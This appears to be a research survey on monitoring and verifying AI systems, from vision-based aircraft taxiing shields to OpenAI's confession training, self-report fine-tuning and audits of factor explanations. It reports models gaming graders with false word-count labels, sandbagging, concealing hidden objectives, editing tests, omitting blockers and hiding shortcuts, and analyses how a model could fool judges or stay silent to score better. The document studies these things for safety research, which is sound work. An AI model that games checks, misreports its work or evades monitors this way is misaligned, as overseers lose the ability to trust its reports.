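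The combined contract guarantees that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if there is daylight, the lens is clean and the aircraft starts near the line. It doesn't have to assume a clear image or an accurate estimate, because another component guarantees each of them. Engineers can develop each component separately, and can replace the network without repeating the proof for the controller if the new network satisfies the same contract.

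In the 2023 work, the controller and motion model satisfy a contract in which A is the computed assumption and G is the safety rule. A complete proof would also have to show that the camera and network always satisfy A, which Păsăreanu and colleagues considered infeasible. Instead, the monitor stops the system when A fails. Other projects also lack such a proof. Researchers have written *perception contracts* that limit how wrong a vision system may be, and used them to prove that a car stays in its lane. But as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains, these researchers only tested on data whether the vision system stays within those limits.

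*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that the assumption A implies the guarantee G. Every run in which A fails therefore counts as a success. If there is daylight in 60% of runs, and the network delivers accurate estimates in 90% of those, it satisfies its contract in 94% of all runs (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), even if it never does so in the dark. A checker should therefore also report how often A holds.

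### What the monitor misses

The monitor tracks the aircraft through a motion model, so it can miss a danger that the model leaves out. Suppose the camera freezes and the network keeps reporting "centre, heading straight". These estimates satisfy the assumption, and the monitor will accept them forever, because in the model an aircraft that heads straight and goes straight never leaves its band. But "straight" includes a heading of 10 degrees. At 5 metres per second, the taxiing speed in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), an aircraft with that heading moves sideways at 0.87 metres per second and would go from the centre line to the 8-metre limit in about nine seconds without an alarm.

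The same mismatch can stop a safe aircraft. If an aircraft drifts into the right band and the network correctly reports this, the controller turns left. The monitor's model still had the aircraft in the centre, so after the turn it places the aircraft in the left band, pointing left. If the aircraft then returns to the centre and the network correctly reports "centre, heading straight", the monitor aborts the run because its model requires a right turn.

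The monitor accepts any first estimate because it treats the aircraft as starting in the centre, where any single move is safe. If the aircraft actually starts in the right band, a first estimate that causes a right turn would take it off the taxiway. The safety rule also doesn't cover obstacles, so the monitor would accept steering along the centre line even if a parked vehicle were in the way.

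Such omissions seem to be common. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on systems in which software controls physical equipment. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% sensing or perception, and the papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly. Many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states. Engineers can record known assumptions in a safety argument, but a run-time monitor checks only those that somebody has encoded. Statistical tests for changed data may detect some of the unknown ones.

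### Shields and monitors for learned perception

The 2023 monitor can only accept an estimate or abort. More recent work uses *shields*, which block unsafe commands and let the controller choose among the rest. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) makes the network output a prediction set of possible positions. The shield allows a command only if it is safe for every position in the set. The motion model also includes a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator changes the result of a command.

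Raising the target coverage of the prediction sets from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures in a simulated taxiing task, but the larger sets more often left the aircraft stuck with no permitted command. Scarbro and colleagues left a proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes the steering, and therefore how often the aircraft visits each position, so the new images are no longer exchangeable with the ones used to calibrate the sets.

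*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) deals with this problem by estimating a separate range for the error rate at each true position. These rates do not depend on how often the aircraft is in that position. The shield tracks every probability distribution over positions that is consistent with those ranges and the position estimates so far, and permits a command only if it is probably safe under all of them. The table shows the paper's TaxiNet results over 20 steps, with each shield at the setting that gave the fewest failures.

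| Perception data | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TaxiNet error data | Single error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Original TaxiNet error data | Ranges of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Simulated camera images | Prediction sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Simulated camera images | Ranges of error rates | 32% | 46% | 22% |

In 200 simulated runs of each method, using ranges instead of single rates reduced failures by 10 percentage points. Prediction sets led to fewer failures than ranges, mainly because the shield blocked nearly every run. None of these systems is close to safe enough for an aircraft. The formal guarantee also weakens over long runs. If the shield ensures a 95% chance of safety at each step, the guaranteed chance over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If new lighting pushes the error rates outside the estimated ranges, the guarantee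 no longer applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this risk by verifying a model with ranges of probabilities and then validating it in the environment where the system will operate.

Monitors that block too much are a general problem. Designers usually don't let safety monitors use the outputs of learned components, which keeps the monitors verifiable but limits their performance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a monitor can use those outputs without losing its safety guarantee, and applies them to obstacle detection in autonomous vehicles.

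Many newer robots never calculate a position that a monitor could check. They act on embeddings, the same kind of numerical representation that language models use for text. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing the rules in terms of these embeddings, so that the monitor doesn't need a separate position estimate. But when two situations have similar embeddings, one may be safe and the other unsafe. TaxiNet's monitor, by contrast, used bands and headings that an engineer could compare with a real taxiway.

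## Language models trained to report their own failures

TaxiNet's monitor enforces one safety rule, which engineers wrote in advance. A language model gets new requirements with almost every request, and many are implicit. For example, someone who asks for a working program rarely adds that the model must not cheat on the program's tests. In an experiment described in December 2025, OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to list each request's requirements and report whether its answer had met them. OpenAI calls this report a *confession*.

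### The report and its separate reward

After the model has answered, a system message, which comes from the operator and not the user, requests the report. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), it has three parts:

1. all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them
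3. any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls that came up

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, that exact counts were hard to ensure. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could mislead a careless grader. In OpenAI's English version, the first three sentences are labeled 12, 18 and 12 but have 11, 19 and 20 words. In its confession, the model marked the sport requirement as met and the word-count requirement as not met, and pointed out that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

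The checker is another language model, which OpenAI calls the judge. It scores the report on whether the list of objectives is complete, whether the analysis is accurate and whether the report covers the uncertainties. The judge has no answer key, so it checks the report against the user's request and the model's answer. In this example, it could count the words in the first sentence. Because the method needs no answer key, OpenAI can add it to any training task. It did so in a quarter of the training runs, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

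The judge's score affects only the reward for the report, and the answer keeps its own reward whatever the report contains. Suppose the answer and the report can each earn 1 point, and the model has already earned the answer's point by cheating. If an admission cancelled that point, a truthful model would get at most 1 point. A model that denied cheating would get 1 + s points on average, where s is the probability that the judge believes the denial, so lying would earn more whenever it had any chance of success. With separate rewards, an admission earns 1 + v points on average, where v is the probability that the judge accepts it, and a denial still earns 1 + s. Admitting the cheating therefore earns more if v is greater than s.

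Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that v is usually greater. They consider a programming task where a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. A model that maximises its reward will use the trick. Denying it afterwards might also fool the judge half the time. But an admission can include evidence, such as the line of code that detects the test, so the judge need only check that line. If the judge accepts such an admission 90% of the time, admitting the trick averages 0.9 points and denying it 0.5. The argument therefore holds even when the judge is easy to fool, and it is strongest for blatant cheating, where the evidence is clearest.

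The answer and the report receive separate rewards. But the same weights produce both, so training on reports could still affect the answers, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI ran 12 tests that differed from the training tasks and tended to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing facts, violating instructions or cheating. One required a script that takes essentially zero seconds to run, which is impossible. On average, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases.

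The model broke the rules without confessing in about 4.4% of all cases, including those with no violation. Quartz, a news site, incorrectly reported this figure as the share of rule-breaking cases in which the model failed to confess. If a model breaks the rules in 8 of 100 runs and confesses in 4 of those 8, its unconfessed violations make up 4% of all runs but 50% of the runs in which it broke the rules.

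The admission rate among the misbehaving cases is lower and varies more. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the paper by Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues, reports that the model admitted its misbehaviour at least half the time in 11 of the 12 tests. For the five tests of hallucination, meaning invented facts, it gives these shares of all answers:

| | Admitted a hallucination | Did not admit one |
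|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model reported 39.2/42.1, or 93%, of its hallucinations. The four shares add up to only 95.3%, however, and the rate would be 84% if all the missing cases were unreported hallucinations. A clean report was still informative, since between 6% and 15% of answers with one contained a hallucination, compared with almost half of all answers. But the model also reported a hallucination in about a fifth of the answers that had none, so an operator who discarded every answer with a reported hallucination would lose many good ones.

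Almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This fits the argument about evidence, since a model can only produce evidence of a fault it has detected. Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, so they could be useful for future models whose reasoning people cannot read.

### Training with a judge that cannot count

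In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, as in the chef's letter, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model found ways to exploit this, including the false labels, and the judge detected fewer and fewer of the answers that broke the rule. Meanwhile, the share of these violations the model confessed rose to nearly 100%.

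The same judge could reward honest reports while accepting dishonest answers because admissions are easier to check. The judge has to count the words in every sentence to check an answer, but only has to confirm one error that the report has already located to check an admission. The judge could also have rewarded false admissions, but the reports remained accurate when the model had followed the rule.

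The experiment had no comparison run in which the model learned the same tricks without confession training. OpenAI's researchers expected that confessions in such a run would have stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Critics thought the confessions might have improved anyway, because a model that has learned a trick may become better at recognising it. The result therefore shows that a weak judge did not corrupt the confessions, but not how much the training improved them. Word counts are also an unusually easy case, because a few lines of code could have checked every sentence exactly.

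### What happened to the reports after training

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer and somewhat better version of the training. For each test, they gave a separate judge a definition of the bad behaviour, and it sorted the reports into five categories. A report could:

- state that the behaviour had caused the model to fail an objective
- mention the behaviour elsewhere, for example under uncertainties
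- state that it was unclear whether the behaviour had occurred
- leave the behaviour out
- deny it

When the model had behaved badly, training moved many reports from "unclear" to a definite admission that it had failed an objective. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most reports already denied the bad behaviour or didn't mention it.

Results worsened on one test, the sandbagging test, where fewer confessions counted as full admissions after training. In this test, the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, and it may deliberately give wrong answers to stay below that threshold. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

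The result depends partly on how the bad behaviour is defined. These reports disclose it if the definition is "answered at most half the questions correctly", but not if the definition includes the motive. OpenAI's researchers accepted that confessions are currently better at showing what a model did than why. This is a serious limit because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary failure. A judge can check answers against an answer key, but establishing a motive requires changing the situation, for example by removing the threat and running the test again. Critics were also concerned that the trained model did worse than the untrained one on the test closest to strategic deception, and asked OpenAI to find out why before using the method widely. OpenAI's researchers agreed that it needed more study before deployment.

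### When the report says that all is well

The argument that a model scores higher by reporting honestly depends on s, the probability that the judge accepts a false report, and critics doubted that s would stay low for more capable models. The judge can quickly confirm an admission, but it has to search the whole answer for faults to confirm that nothing went wrong, which may be as hard as the original task. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge will misunderstand and mark the report as inaccurate. The model then earns an average of 0.999 points if it hides the tampering and 0.95 if it admits it. It could make the false report more convincing by admitting a few trivial faults.

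This resembles *eliciting latent knowledge*, a research problem that Paul Christiano and others described several years earlier. Suppose a system guards a diamond, and people reward its reports after looking at a camera image. The system could learn to report whether the diamond is there, or to report what people will conclude from the image. Both approaches produce the same reports until someone tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. After that, only reporting what people will conclude earns the reward. Similarly, a model could learn to report whatever its judge is likely to believe.

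OpenAI's researchers replied that a model can rarely predict a judge perfectly, and that if the model has any doubt about the judgement, admitting the failure with evidence is safer. They were also working on giving the judge more computing time than the model, and on heavily penalising reports that omit tampering or a judgement call. A report only has to disclose a difficult decision, such as whether a borderline request was safe to answer, so the judge can reward the disclosure even if nobody knows the right decision.

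These measures lower s, but not necessarily below v. In the tampering example, s would have to fall from 99.9% to below 95%, so the judge would need to detect more than one omission in twenty. A large penalty for omissions could compensate for rare detection. With a penalty of 100 points, a model that stayed silent would earn 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 points on average, less than the 0.95 for honesty. But the penalty would also encourage models to admit to things they had not done, because a judge that mistakenly detected an omission would impose the same penalty.

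Language models acting as judges do sometimes mistake honest reports for false ones. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether models could use a verified record to tell the two apart. In one condition, Qwen 32B identified 93% of the lying reporters but only 84% of the honest ones, and the larger Qwen 72B recognised only 62% of the honest ones. The setting differed from OpenAI's, and the models had a reliable record, which a judge of confessions usually lacks. If OpenAI's judge made similar errors, it would sometimes penalise a true report that nothing went wrong, which may be one reason for the false admissions in the hallucination tests.

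Another proposal is to plant tasks with a known way to cheat, so that the judge knows what a complete report should contain. The model would then have to report just as honestly on tasks where nobody knows how it could cheat, and it might not if it could recognise the planted tasks.

### Testing where a model would otherwise lie

OpenAI's tests provoked bad behaviour, but did not necessarily lead the model to lie about it afterwards. Critics noted that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the confession training. OpenAI's researchers examined its failed confessions and found no intentional omissions before or after the training. If the model was not lying to begin with, the results probably improved because its reports became more thorough. More thorough reports are useful, but they are not evidence that the method can correct dishonesty.

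The researchers accepted that they had not chosen tests that provoke dishonest confessions. They doubted that the model had merely learned its judge's preferences, because the training judge scored general accuracy while the test judge checked for a particular behaviour. However, they noticed that the training judge gave longer reports higher scores, and a longer report is more likely to mention any given fault. False admissions also rose slightly on some tests. The researchers preferred to scale up the training rather than build a model that lies in its confessions and then correct it. The critics had asked only for a test in which the untrained model already lies when questioned.

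Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used such a test in *Spilling the Beans*. They gave an AI agent a user's task and a hidden objective, told it not to reveal the objective, and then questioned it. The original model lied. They then used *self-report fine-tuning*, which trains a model to give wrong answers to some factual questions and to admit it when asked. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, here only 770 examples. None of the examples contained a hidden objective, yet the fine-tuned model usually admitted to having one when questioned in the test. The F1 score for detection, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The model's answers also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the objectives, compared with none before.

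A model that learns to admit wrong answers in this way also learns to give them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a similar method and tested it on factual questions that it had answered correctly before the training. The fine-tuned model got 48% of them wrong, compared with 43% for a model trained with the original method. Developers can therefore use the method to question a copy of a model, but not to train the model that customers use.

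Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by training the model on its own mistakes. The error rate fell to 11%, but much of the gain in honesty was lost too. In one test, they presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told the model to defend it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on supplied errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was only 5 points, the same as for the untrained model. They tested two explanations for this and found little support for either.

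The result matters for OpenAI's method, which also trains on the model's own answers. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, while Chaurasia and colleagues used about a thousand examples and mostly one training run per variant. Still, the result is a reason to test confessions when the model is under pressure to conceal, before relying on them.

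Researchers at Anthropic studied whether it helps to give a model a separate channel for honest reports, in which they rewarded only honesty. The channel did no better than training the model to be honest in ordinary conversation, which raised its honesty from 27% to 52% on average in five unfamiliar tests. Three of those tests used models that the researchers had trained to lie. *Split Personality Training* separates reporting from answering more strictly by putting the honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers switch on only after the main model has answered. Training the adapter therefore can't change the main model's answers.

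### Questions nobody asked

Even an honest model may leave out something important if the report has no place for it. Barak and colleagues write that a model might confess honestly to questions people ask, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for." The three-part form reduces this risk by making the model list the objectives itself, including implicit ones. But the judge can notice a missing objective only if it identifies that objective independently, so the model is not penalized for omitting an objective that the judge also misses.

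OpenAI's researchers see chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another program reads the model's reasoning, as complementary to confessions. The reasoning has no fixed form, so it can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. In January, they tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or a bias on the model's answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions improved the results in some. Confessions were designed to report rule-breaking, so a test of whether the monitor can detect cheating would be a fairer comparison.

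Attackers can also exploit a fixed form. In one jailbreaking competition, a participant extracted hidden information from more than 20 models by getting them to write it in a supposedly private field next to the public answer. OpenAI's researchers replied that a model should accept a request for a confession only from the system message, and that the report could disclose that the model had withheld something without revealing what.

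### Behaviour learned in fine-tuning

A confession covers one answer, but a developer may also want to know what a model has learned to do in general. Fine-tuning can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know which trigger to try.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on eight datasets, seven of which taught an unusual behaviour. One version answered in French whenever a prompt began with a rare code word, and another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. They compared each model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data with its activity on ordinary prompts. They then trained an adapter that keeps this difference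 active while the model answers general questions about itself, such as whether its responses are unusual in any way.

They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method that trains one adapter for use on many models. This measure is generous, because if each answer independently had a 20% chance of being right, at least one of five would be right 67% of the time. The new method invented a behaviour in 29% of its answers, compared with 59% for the earlier one, so an auditor would have to separate the real behaviours from many invented ones.

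There is evidence that the reports reflect what the model has learned and do not merely repeat its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the French-speaking model at five stages of its fine-tuning. At the first two stages, before it had learned to respond reliably to the code word, the model gave a correct report for at most 8% of the questions. After it had learned to respond reliably, it gave one for more than 50%.

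However, the reports do not identify the trigger. A model may correctly report that it switches to French but wrongly add that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish. Without the correct trigger, the report is hard to check automatically. A program that sent the model a thousand ordinary prompts, or a thousand with Spanish greetings, would get English answers and might reject the true claim that it switches to French. The method also requires access to the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

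Broader self-assessments have a similar weakness. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them harmful in unrelated conversations, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured the models' harmfulness and asked them to rate themselves on scales such as "harmless" to "harmful". Across 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-assessed harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

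A checker that used these ratings to decide whether retraining had worked could still be wrong, because the ratings from the models trained on trivia overstated the improvement. Their average self-assessment fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop of more than three quarters, while their measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, a drop of less than half. The two scales are not directly comparable, partly because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten responses to each prompt.

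### Omissions and incentives in newer models

AI agents now complete long tasks and report on them to users without being specifically asked for a confession. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied coding tasks in which a test conflicted with the written specification, and recorded 467 episodes in which agents based on five models cheated. In 454 (97%), two judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning. What the agents then told the user varied widely between models. One agent edited the test file, reasoned that a human auditor would understand, and submitted no report at all. Few of these omissions were therefore due to ignorance, unlike the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests. It would be useful to know whether the agents would have admitted cheating if asked to confess.

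A newer model can be worse at reporting its failures than an older one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". A user who gets a finished-looking analysis may not realise that the model never opened one of the files. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models could often report an obstacle when told to. A program could also catch some of these omissions by comparing the model's report with a log of failed file requests.

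An accident at Google shows how training can increase omissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty reduced the model's discussion of shortcuts more than its use of them.

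The accident involved reasoning rather than confessions, but penalising a model for what it confesses would create the same incentive. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour would favour both models that behave well and models that hide their bad behaviour. OpenAI's separate reward avoids this problem only as long as developers keep confessions out of the answer's reward, and they may be tempted to include them once they reveal a common form of cheating. It is safer to repair the task. If a model confesses to passing a programming test by detecting the test's file name, the developer can change the test so that the trick no longer works, without penalising the model for admitting it.

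## Reports of which inputs mattered, checked by changing the inputs

A program can check some reports by experiment, whereas the judge in OpenAI's experiment had to read an answer and decide whether the model's report about it was true. If a model reports that an applicant's income decided a loan, the program can change the income, ask again and see whether the decision changes. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it names what actually influenced the output, which a plausible explanation may not do. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such experiments to score models' reports, and showed that a score that normally rewards honesty can reward silence instead, depending on which parts of a report the program checks.

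### How faithful models' explanations are

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested faithfulness by adding cues to prompts that pushed language models towards a particular answer. A cue might be the sentence "My teacher believes the answer is A". The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations often didn't mention them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models are swayed by such cues less and less often. The test now reveals little about these models, because an explanation doesn't need to mention a cue that had no effect on the answer.

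Mayne and colleagues instead started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short case descriptions from seven datasets, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign, and asked each model for a decision and an explanation. Five models then predicted how the model that gave the explanation would decide a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. Each made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of every 20 errors, or 30%.

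A model's own explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model, slightly more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and another model's removed 31.7%. The advantage in the other families was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks, but most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

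Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Explanations removed only 6.0% of the predictors' errors on moral dilemmas, the lowest share of the seven datasets, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

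Some apparent unfaithfulness is randomness. A model can give different answers to the same question, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by asking two models the same questions many times. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have removed only 77.8% of the errors. The explanations removed 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

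### Measuring the influence of each factor

An explanation in free text is hard for a program to compare with an experiment. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the input into *factors*, such as the paragraphs of a document or the numbers in a maths problem. The model answers the question and then rates how much each factor influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. The program replaces one factor at a time and asks again. The true influence of factor j is the probability that a random replacement changes the answer:

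Δⱼ = P(answer with factor j replaced ≠ original answer).

In one example, a manager must choose between a punctual candidate with three years of experience and one who arrives five minutes late but has five years. The job requires punctuality, and the model chooses the punctual candidate. Removing the requirement changes the choice, so the job requirements have an influence of 1. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" in the description of the punctual candidate does not change the choice, so identity has an influence of 0.

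The program cannot try every replacement, so it tries n of them and calculates the share Dⱼ that changed the answer. On average, Dⱼ equals the true influence Δⱼ, and its variance is Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n. With a true influence of 0.5 and three trials, Dⱼ will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and its variance is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. If the true influence is 0 or 1, every trial gives the same result, so the variance is 0.

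The *Counterfactual Brier Score* applies the Brier score's squared error to these results. If the model reports pⱼ for factor j, its score is

−Σ(pⱼ − Dⱼ)²,

where the sum covers the factors that the program checks. For each of them, the expected penalty is

(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n.

As with the ordinary Brier score, the report affects only the first term. The second term is noise from the limited number of trials. If the program checks every factor, or chooses factors independently of the report, the model scores best by reporting the true influences.

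Each trial means asking the model again, so checking every paragraph of a ten-paragraph question three times requires 30 extra answers. A developer will usually want to check only some factors, and the rule for choosing them is the *audit rule*.

### Why silence can score better than honesty

The obvious choice is to check the factors that the model reports as important. *Proportional auditing* does this by making a factor's chance of being checked proportional to its reported influence. A factor reported at 0.6 is three times as likely to be checked as one reported at 0.2, and a factor reported at 0 is never checked.

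Suppose a question has two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5, and the program can check one of them with three trials. An honest model reports 0.5 for both factors. It scores −0.083 on average, whichever factor the program checks, because the score penalizes noise in the trials even though the model's reports are correct. A model that reports 0 for both factors avoids this penalty and scores 0, because the program has nothing to check.

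The result changes if the program picks one of the two factors at random, regardless of what the model reports. The penalty for not reporting a factor is then 0.5² = 0.25 for the false report and 0.083 for the noise.

| How the program chooses the factor | Honest report (0.5 and 0.5) | Silent report (0 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the report | −0.083 | 0 |
| At random, regardless of the report | −0.083 | −0.333 |

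The zero in the first row depends on Zhang and colleagues' stated convention that the program makes no checks if the model reports no influence for any factor. A developer could instead have the program check a random factor in that case. But the model could avoid the random check by reporting a small influence for a factor that has none. For example, if a third factor has no influence and the model reports 0.01 for it and 0 for the other two, the program uses its only check on the third factor, and the penalty is 0.0001.

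Giving the model a bonus for every reported factor that the program checks creates the opposite problem, because it can reward the model for reporting influences that do not exist. If the bonus is 0.25 and the model reports 0.3 for a factor with no influence, each check of that factor gives a net reward of 0.25 − 0.3² = 0.16.

Checks that depend on the report can work under other scoring rules. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, studied students who grade one another's work as good or bad while a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) analysed the simpler rule of checking every grade with the same probability. In the 2019 scheme, a student earns a reward only if the assistant checks the grade and agrees with it, so students want to be checked. A model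 under the Counterfactual Brier Score, however, can only lose from a check.

The assistant checks the rarer grade more often. In one example, 80% of assignments are good, a careful grader is right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of grading carefully. The formulas then have the assistant check about 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "bad" ones. A lazy student who always writes "good" will usually agree with the assistant but rarely be checked, while one who always writes "bad" will be checked more often but usually disagree, so neither can expect to gain more than a careful student. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to grade 18% of the assignments, compared with 50% under the fixed rule. The instructor must know how common each grade is and how accurate the graders are, which a developer checking a new model may not know.

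### Reserving some checks

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise called an audit floor. The program allocates a share α of its checks without regard to the report and the rest in proportion to the report. In the example with two factors, honesty still scores −0.083, while silence now scores −0.333α, so honesty is better only if α exceeds 25%. With n trials per check, the threshold in this example is 1/(n + 1), so more trials allow a smaller floor.

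They suggest that a floor of 10% is enough in practice, but whether it is depends on the influences. With a 10% floor in the example, staying silent scores −0.033, which is still better than the score for reporting honestly. Their general formula can give much higher thresholds. If only one of five factors has any influence, that influence is 1/3, and the program uses three trials, the floor has to exceed about 77%.

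Their theorem also compares honesty only with complete silence, and a partial omission can score higher than either. Suppose one factor has an influence of 1 and another has 0.5, with one check, three trials and a floor of 10%. Complete silence scores −0.067 and honesty scores −0.029. A model that reports the first factor honestly and hides the second scores −0.017, because nearly all the checks go to the factor that has no noise.

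A developer could also remove the noise penalty. With at least two trials, the program can use the same results to estimate the noise as D(1 − D)/(n − 1) and add this amount back to the score. With three trials, the added amount is 1/9 if one or two of the answers changed and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.083 in the first example. An honest report then has an expected score of 0 under any audit rule, and every false report has a negative expected score as long as each factor has some chance of being checked. Even a very small floor on that chance would make honesty the best choice on average, although if checks were too rare, the expected scores of honest and false reports would differ only slightly.

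### Experiments with simulated and real models

Zhang and colleagues collected reports from five commercial models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. They used 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), HotpotQA, BBQ (questions that test for social bias) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with supporting facts). Running three trials for every factor required about 70,000 extra answers.

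On the rescaled score, 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible. The models averaged 0.965 on GSM8K, 0.783 on HotpotQA, 0.709 on BBQ and 0.458 on StrategyQA. Even an uninformative report that rated every factor 0.5 would score at least 0.75, because it would never be off by more than 0.5. The averages on BBQ and StrategyQA were below that, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.861 on StrategyQA.

To test the incentives, the researchers simulated an agent that knew the measured influences and searched for the report with the best expected score. Under proportional auditing, it reported that 36.9% of all factors had no influence when they did have some, and it reported the other 63.1% truthfully. When the researchers added a bonus, the agent exaggerated the influence of the same percentage of factors, 63.1%, all of which had none. This suggests that the agent without a bonus had hidden every factor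 that had an influence and reported truthfully only on those that had none.

With checks that ignored the report, the agent was always truthful, and with a 10% floor it reported about 98% of factors truthfully. Two other proper scoring rules gave the same pattern. A 10% floor was probably enough because most of the measured influences were exactly 0 or 1, so there was little noise to avoid. In StrategyQA, for example, the only replacement was to delete a fact, and a model that answers deterministically will respond the same way each time the program deletes the same fact. A developer whose factors often have intermediate influences will probably need a larger floor.

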